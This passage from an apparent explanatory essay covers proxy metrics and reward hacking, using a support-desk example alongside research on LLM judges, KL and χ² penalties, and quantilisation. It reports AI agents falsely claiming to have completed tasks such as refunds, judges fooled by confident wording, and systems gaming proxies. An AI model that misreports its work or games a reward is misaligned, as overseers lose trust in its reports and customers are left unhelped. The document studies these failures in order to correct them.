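Pinterest then tested some of its findings in its live system. It trained its ranker to avoid Pins that people open and leave within a second. Overall results improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement declined among less active users. Wang and colleagues found that a half-second threshold worked better for that group, and after the change, the trend in active users was positive for both groups. An average over all users would have hidden the problem. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes routinely checking for this by scoring a proxy's reliability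 and finding the groups of users for whom it fails.

### Retention is a proxy too

Retention is often closer to the goal than clicks are, because people can stop using a service that wastes their time. Sigerson and colleagues recount that Microsoft once deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. People at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. The harm was visible in the number of returning users, but a count of searches could have made the worse version look better.

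But people also return out of habit or because they have no alternative. A company locked into a software contract will keep contacting the support desk however bad it is, and a customer who returns every day probably has a problem that nobody has fixed.

Early signs of retention also need checking. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found in *Save, Revisit, Retain* that Pinterest users who soon went back to a saved Pin were more active over the following month. They warn, however, that active users may simply come back sooner. Better evidence comes from a two-month live test on 24 million users, in which training the ranker to predict these return visits raised the number of active users by 0.1%. This supports using return visits as an early sign of retention, but the test did not measure whether people were glad they had returned.

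### Surveys that few people answer

Asking users can reveal what a proxy metric misses, if enough of them reply. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe a personalised news email for which clicks were an incomplete measure because many readers only look at the headlines. They sent a short weekly survey with one question about each aspect of the experience, but very few people responded.

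A low response rate is most harmful when satisfied and dissatisfied people respond at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied customers answer a survey but only 2% of the other 400 do. The company receives 60 good ratings and 8 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 88% instead of 60%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. It is better to choose a few hundred customers at random and spend the money on getting responses from nearly all of them. The Twitter audit avoided this problem by recruiting people who agreed to rate every tweet they were shown.

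Even when customers give complete answers, they often do so before they can know whether a fix has worked. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Real customers may judge better, since the raters were reading transcripts and had no refund of their own at stake.

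### Model judges that pass bad work

Companies increasingly ask a language model to judge whether a conversation succeeded, because it can read every transcript cheaply. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Bodhwani and colleagues tested one judge that saw only the conversation, and 32.7% of the cases it rated satisfactory had failed, compared with 40.2% of all cases. When the judge could also see the task and the agent's actions, and was told to check whether the problem was resolved, 20.0% of the cases it rated satisfactory had failed.

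The better judge ranked 25 agent set-ups in nearly the right order overall (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' true success rates differed by less than 10 points, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. The loss in the support-desk example is only 1.6 points, so a judge like this could easily rank the worse system higher.

Confident wording is one cause of false passes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that the records contradicted. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The difference suggests that independent checks help, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways.

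Advani asked five models to distinguish these false claims from real successes. Given one of each, the best set-up would pick out the false claim about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Providing the full task specification did not raise this figure. This test is harder than the one in *GAUGE* because it leaves out failures that the agent admitted. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 83% on new tasks, but training an agent to avoid its warnings might only teach the agent to use different words.

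Judges also miss other faults. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accept a screen because it resembles the right one, overlook an unfinished part of a task, or ignore a condition such as "cheapest". *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a booking tool returned a payment error, the agent announced a successful booking, and a judge with generic instructions passed the attempt. After a model revised the instructions using known failures, false passes fell from 9 to 6 out of 52. These are too few cases to rely on, and the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 real successes under either set of instructions.

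A judge's errors can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the support desk's lasting fixes and 40% of everything else. The measured success rates are then 76.0% for the old system and 75.2% for the new one, so the true loss of 1.6 points appears as 0.8. If the new system also writes more confident closing messages, and the judge passes 50% of its failures instead of 40%, the new system scores 78.2% and appears better. The company should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system, using a random sample of tickets whose outcomes it has checked some other way.

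### Users who adapt

People's behaviour can change as they get used to a system. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment in which notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later. Adaptation can also make results worse. Customers who have received several useless stock replies may stop reporting problems, which would reduce the number of both tickets and reopened tickets.

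To detect this, the company can switch customers to the new system in random batches a month apart. If, in the same week, customers who have had it for three months do worse than those who have just received it, the season or a faulty software release can't explain the difference.

Some adaptation by customers appears only after a full launch. If 1% of customers have the new system, anyone is unlikely to post advice on which words move a ticket up the queue. Randomising whole client companies instead of individual customers would reveal some of this adaptation, because colleagues share tips, but it requires more customers for the same precision. Short tests also miss people who rarely contact the desk, who may respond differently.

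### Reading the pattern

A single comparison between an old and a new system usually can't distinguish drift from a metric that was weak all along. To tell the two apart, the company needs records from before anyone optimised for the metric and at least one earlier version of the trained system.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The proxy metric rises with each version, while the closer measure rises at first and then stalls or falls | Proxy drift |
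| The proxy metric had little relation to the closer measure in the old records, and raising it never helped | A weak metric from the start |
| The proxy metric rises, and the closer measure improves or stays within the acceptable loss for every important group, including at later follow-ups | No problem found |
| The proxy metric rises, but the interval for the closer measure includes both no change and an unacceptable loss | Unclear, so the test needs more cases or more time |
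| The closer measure falls equally in the holdout | Something outside the system, such as a faulty product release |

Gao and colleagues produced the first pattern with reward models, though a company will have a few versions to compare instead of a smooth curve. The support-desk test fits the fourth pattern if the measure is lasting fixes per ticket and the company can accept a loss of, say, 2 points. To settle the matter, the company could run a larger test comparing the old system, the first trained version and the current one. If the first version produced more lasting fixes than the old system and the current version produces fewer than the first, the extra training has caused drift. If neither version improved on the old system, closures were probably a poor target from the start.

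## Choosing a correction

The test results narrow the choice of remedy. If extra training caused the harm, going back to an earlier version of the system may be enough. If the metric was a poor target from the start, training less on it won't help, and the company needs a different measure. The problem may also be in the training examples, or in how people set targets and use the system's output.

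### Changing the measure

The most direct correction is to train on a label closer to the goal. In the health-care case, a new label built from existing records removed most of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same scores. A support desk that logs only closures would have to collect new records, for example by phoning customers two weeks after their tickets close. The new label can also be incomplete, as the health index probably was for people who rarely see a doctor.

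Survey answers can cover part of the goal that behaviour doesn't record. If a company trains a model to predict those answers, the model's errors become part of the target. Using survey answers can also remove something valuable. For example, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences hid tweets written by their political opponents.

Another option is to average several metrics of the same goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that this might weaken Goodhart effects by reducing noise, but leave it for future work. If four metrics each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.25. If half of that variance comes from an error common to all the metrics, the result is 0.625, and adding metrics would never bring it below 0.5. Developers similarly use ensembles of reward models, which *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) lists among the known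 ways to reduce over-optimisation. But reward models trained on the same ratings may share an error, such as scoring long replies too highly.

Averaging metrics can't restore a value that all of them omit. In the four-attribute model of a content feed, optimising two attributes to the limit gave a true value of 14.1. Adding a third raises this to 17.3, because the system divides its budget among three attributes at about 5.8 each. The fourth still falls to zero, and a feed that began with all four at 5 drops from a true value of 20 to 17.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that unlimited harm can follow from any proxy that omits at least one attribute, so under their conditions measuring 99 attributes out of 100 is not enough to rule it out.

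An extra metric solves the problem if it covers the last omitted value and the weights are about right. Otherwise, something has to stop the system from sacrificing omitted values to raise the measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system holds every unmeasured attribute constant, and the proxy weights the measured ones as people do, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Suppose two measured attributes start at 2 and two unmeasured ones at 5, for a true value of 14. If the unmeasured attributes stay at 5, maximising the proxy raises the measured ones to 5 and the true value to 20. Without that restriction, the unmeasured attributes fall to zero and the true value ends at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave a large and partly unknown set of values unchanged.

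A guardrail metric applies this idea to a value that somebody does measure. The support desk might release a new version only if closures rise and the reopening rate does not. The test has to rule out the largest acceptable loss as well as find no significant rise in reopened tickets. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. People can also game a guardrail, for example by logging a repeat complaint as a new ticket.

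### Changing the data

If a filter removed good examples, developers can put them back. In the example with 100 support transcripts, restoring the slower half cuts the share of unsolved tickets from 80% to 40%, but training on all 100 would still teach the model to give up on many customers. Someone would have to read the transcripts and keep only the 60 that solved the problem.

Some examples dropped from the training data should be put back and counted as failures, as Cursor did with invalid tool calls. Filtering out bad examples can change the form of the harm without ending it, as happened in the booking experiment with simulated users. Telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable may stop the cheating from spreading, but it does not remove the shortcut.

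Old records don't contain outcomes for rejected cases, so the organisation has to try some of them. Suppose an employer rejects 900 applicants and interviews a random 45 of them anyway. If 9 pass, the best estimate is that 20% of the 900, or 180, would have passed. The 95% interval runs from 8% to 32%, so the screening is missing good candidates, though it is unclear how many.

The exploring hiring model described earlier made such trials more selectively. Its estimated yield was only modestly below that of the model that did not explore, and far above the recruiters'. The method is unsuitable where a wrong trial could badly hurt someone, for example by giving patients a drug that a model predicts will harm them.

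If managers chose the people who wrote the demonstrations by how many tickets they closed, the demonstrations need an audit. A reviewer can check a random sample of each person's tickets and rank staff by lasting fixes per hour. The staff member who closed 12 tickets an hour without solving any would then rank below the one who solved 6. The comparison has to use similar tickets, because the most careful people may get the hardest cases. The study of the real support assistant did not test this correction, so it is uncertain how much it would improve a trained model.

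### Stopping earlier and choosing less strictly

When a metric helps at first and then does harm, developers can stop before the turning point. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They study systems that write several replies and choose among them by proxy score. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the setting with the highest average true score, using a set of replies that have both proxy scores and trustworthy true scores.

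A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues about best-of-n and similar methods seems too general. It states that as selection gets stricter, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, which would make the threshold easy to find. But suppose a reply is good only if its proxy score is between the 45th and 55th percentiles, or between the 99.8th and 99.95th. A random reply then has a 10% chance of being good. The chance is 2% for the highest-scoring of 10 replies, 47% for the highest-scoring of 1,000, and 1% for the highest-scoring of 10,000. Real rewards may seldom behave this way, but developers should test several settings and not assume that the first peak is the highest.

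A gentler way to select is soft best-of-n, which gives reply i the probability

e^(λr_i) / Σ_j e^(λr_j),

where r_i is its proxy score and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With scores of 3, 2.8 and 1 and λ = 2, the probabilities are 59%, 40% and 1%. Ordinary best-of-n would always send the first reply, even if its small lead came from a scoring error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, finds that such errors matter more as the number of candidates grows, because selection increasingly favours those with overestimated scores.

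*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes correcting the scores instead. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reply's score and then picks the highest, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher original score to be chosen. This can help only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the reward model is wrong. For example, if the reward model overrates flattering replies and the uncertainty estimate for them is low, the method would still pick them.

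### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

A distance penalty lets training continue but lowers the reward as the system moves away from a trusted policy. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. The usual objective is to maximise

E[U] − β D_KL(π‖π₀), where D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here U is the proxy reward, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the trusted one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the goal and the error follow independent normal distributions, the best policy raises the average goal by the goal's variance divided by β, so weakening the penalty keeps raising that average.

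It is hard to choose how strongly to penalise departures from the trusted policy. *ARMOR* (2026) finds that a very strong penalty acts uniformly on all departures, so it can also hold back useful changes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. The paper also cites recent training runs that improved reasoning without any KL penalty.

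*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if reward errors are heavy-tailed (or thick-tailed). As a simplified example, suppose a fault adds t points to a reply's score, and the trusted model produces such a reply with probability 1/t². Training raises that probability to 10/t and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 10 in every row below, while the quality of the replies stays the same.

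| Points added by the fault | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The more extreme the fault, the less the model has to change to get the same gain, so the penalty almost disappears. If the original probability were e^−t, which has a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 in every row and the penalty would still work.

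The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which leaves room for performance on the real goal to improve. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to keep it near a target. Once the average score is high, the model can raise its score more by making its faults more extreme and letting quality slip.

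Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 replies from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Returning the highest-scoring string in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A heavy-tailed failure therefore seems unlikely for these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

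Even when scoring errors have light tails, selecting replies by score can fail to improve quality if the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, and scoring errors are large for replies within one standard deviation of average quality but zero for all others. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to ordinary replies, so selecting more strongly by score does not help find excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

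Capping the reward for each reply prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Developers of game-playing systems have long limited each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a stock-trading system with capped rewards may be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one. Another option is a stricter distance measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which heavy-tailed proxy rewards made the reference score rise and then fall under a KL penalty, while a penalty based on the Rényi divergence was more reliable.

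### Correlated proxies and a different penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in behaviour they already know. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This excludes cases where the proxy was never related to the goal, or where the new policy improves on the trusted policy by less than hoped.

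One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as the self-driving cars drive much as people do. But a system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so cars on the motorway went faster while those behind the blockage never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

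true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The χ² divergence measures distance as the average of μ(x)/μ₀(x) − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ₀ are how often the new and trusted policies reach a situation and take an action there. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the system moves further, so that the proxy gain is 1.5 but χ² is 9, the bound is −0.375 and no longer rules out harm.

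Their penalty uses χ² instead of the usual KL, so it penalises unfamiliar behaviour much more. An action that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 999 in the χ² average. In the table of faults above, χ² is about 100 in every row, while KL falls towards zero. Even heavier tails would make the χ² penalty fail too, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases because it uses a correlation, which requires finite variances.

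The penalty also applies to the situations a system reaches, not only to the actions it chooses in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the trusted policy, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only actions is equivalent to penalizing situations too for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but the two can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

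The table shows the median true reward from five training runs for each method, at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
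| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every environment, training with the χ² penalty did better than the trusted policy, and training without a penalty did worse. The advantage over KL is clearest for blood sugar and the tomato robot. For the language model, it is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, and the "true" reward came from a larger reward model. In the pandemic simulation, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, so training with the penalty avoided harm but missed most of the possible improvement.

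Choosing the best strength for the correction required the true reward, which a real developer may not have. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest setting it to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), but estimating r also takes a sample of true judgements. Their method assumes a trusted policy worth staying close to, so a support model that already closes tickets unsolved would be a poor starting point. It also needs an extra network, trained alongside the system, to estimate the distance from that policy.

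### Quantilisation

A quantiliser ranks the actions of a trusted policy by proxy score and chooses at random from the top share q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor developed the method at MIRI, whose announcement *New paper* (2015) gives its main guarantee. The expected harm from choosing among the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the trusted policy, and among the top 1% at most 100 times. If one in 10,000 staff replies would do serious damage, choosing from the top 10% could raise that to at most one in 1,000.

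Best-of-10 also can't make any reply more than 10 times as likely. But for the same risk, a quantiliser chooses replies that score higher on the proxy, at the 95th percentile on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

The guarantee is useful only when the trusted policy seldom does harm. Keeping the fastest half of the support transcripts was a form of quantilisation with q = 0.5, and it doubled the share of unsolved tickets, the most the guarantee allows. Quantilisers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. If a system makes ten choices in a row from the top 10%, the limit on expected harm rises from 10 times the trusted policy's for a single choice to 10 billion times for the whole sequence.

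*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method in three simple simulations. Each had a flawed proxy, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. Carey trained models to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations, and compared them with models that imitated all the demonstrations and models that maximised the proxy.

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, because the maximisers gamed the proxy every time. They clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Small samples are a practical difficulty, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The theoretical guarantee also requires a limit on how much the proxy can understate true performance. Only pinball met this condition, but the method did not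 do best there.

### Updating the metric

The attribute in shortest supply can change as a system improves, so a fixed metric may need replacing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can keep a system useful. At each update, people build the proxy from the attributes where a little extra effort would add the most value. Small gains in the proxy then also raise the true value, and people update the proxy again before the system has changed too much.

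Combining updates with a rule that holds everything else constant gives a stronger result. Suppose four attributes start at 8, 4, 4 and 2, which uses the whole budget of 100 and gives a true value of 18. The first proxy covers only the most and least plentiful attributes, 8 and 2. The system does best by bringing both to 5.8, which raises the true value to 19.7. Repeating this with one 5.8 and one 4 brings both to 5 and the true value to 19.8. Doing the same with the remaining pair brings every attribute to 5 and the true value to 20, the maximum.

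This works only under strong assumptions:

- People know which attribute is currently most valuable, including those outside the present proxy.
- They can measure whichever attributes they choose next.
- The system lowers an unmeasured attribute only when that frees resources for a measured one.
- It changes things slowly compared with the time between updates.
- It does not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy or switch it off.

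The first two are the hardest to meet in practice. A platform that can't measure community well-being won't notice when it becomes scarce, and couldn't add it to the proxy even if it did notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that without the third, the best worst-case policy is to switch the system off immediately.

### Weaker rewards, or none

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can encourage work that nobody can measure by removing the rewards for competing tasks, or by restricting those tasks. The employer can't pay for the unmeasured work directly. They use this to explain why a salesperson on commission may have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed salary. The commission already gives the salesperson a reason to do the job, while the official's employer has to rely on rules.

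On the support desk, this argument applies most directly to the staff whose work becomes training data. Ending the bonus for closing tickets removes a reason to close them unsolved, so later transcripts should improve, though the old ones will not change. Some people may work more slowly without the bonus, and the desk can check this by ending it in some teams first.

Halving the model's only reward changes little. The closest counterpart to a fixed wage is training it to imitate checked work without scoring it on speed. The company can also restrict the shortcut, for example by preventing the model from closing a ticket until the customer confirms the fix. However, some customers never reply, so their tickets would stay open.

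### Leaving the decision to people

A company can choose not to automate a decision when it cannot detect the harm in time. Suppose automating data recovery would save £10 a ticket, and each additional failure costs a customer £2,000. The saving disappears if failures rise by half a percentage point. If the present failure rate is 1%, detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 7,700 tickets in each arm of a test. A desk that handles a few hundred such tickets a year would need decades to collect that many.

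The choice does not have to cover the whole service. The desk could automate password resets and leave data recovery to people.

Human decisions are not always better than a model's. Managers who more often overruled the hiring test hired people who left sooner, and doctors who saw the health algorithm's scores corrected little of its bias. Staff who still earn a bonus for each closure may repeat the harm the company wanted to avoid. The company should therefore check a sample of human decisions against the goal, as it would a model's.

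### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Diagnosed fault | First remedy | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| The label never tracked the goal | Train on a closer label | Cases with equal scores still differ on an independent measure |
| A filter kept the wrong examples | Restore the dropped ones and check a sample by hand | Failures are still common in a random sample of the training set |
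| Managers chose the demonstrators by output | Choose them by checked work on similar cases | The model still uses the old shortcuts |
| Nobody knows how rejected cases would have done | Try a small random sample of them | The estimate stays too uncertain to change any decision |
| The metric crowds out a value that somebody can measure | Add a guardrail for that value | The guardrail holds, but complaints about something else rise |
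| The metric helps at first and then does harm | Return to the last version that improved the closer measure | Even that version does worse than the old system in a new test |
| A few cases score far too high | Cap the reward and inspect the highest scores | The highest-scoring cases are still mostly faulty |
| The model exploits a loophole in the reward | Close the loophole and count exploits as failures | The reward keeps rising but results on hidden checks do not |
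| Many small steps lead an agent into unfamiliar situations | Penalise distance in the situations it reaches | It does no better than the trusted policy on the closer measure |
| A different value has become scarce since launch | Update the metric | The closer measure falls again before the next update |
| Staff game a count that feeds the training data | End the reward for the count and leave out the affected records | New records show the same pattern |
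| The company can't detect serious harm in time | Leave the decision to people | A checked sample shows that people make the same errors |
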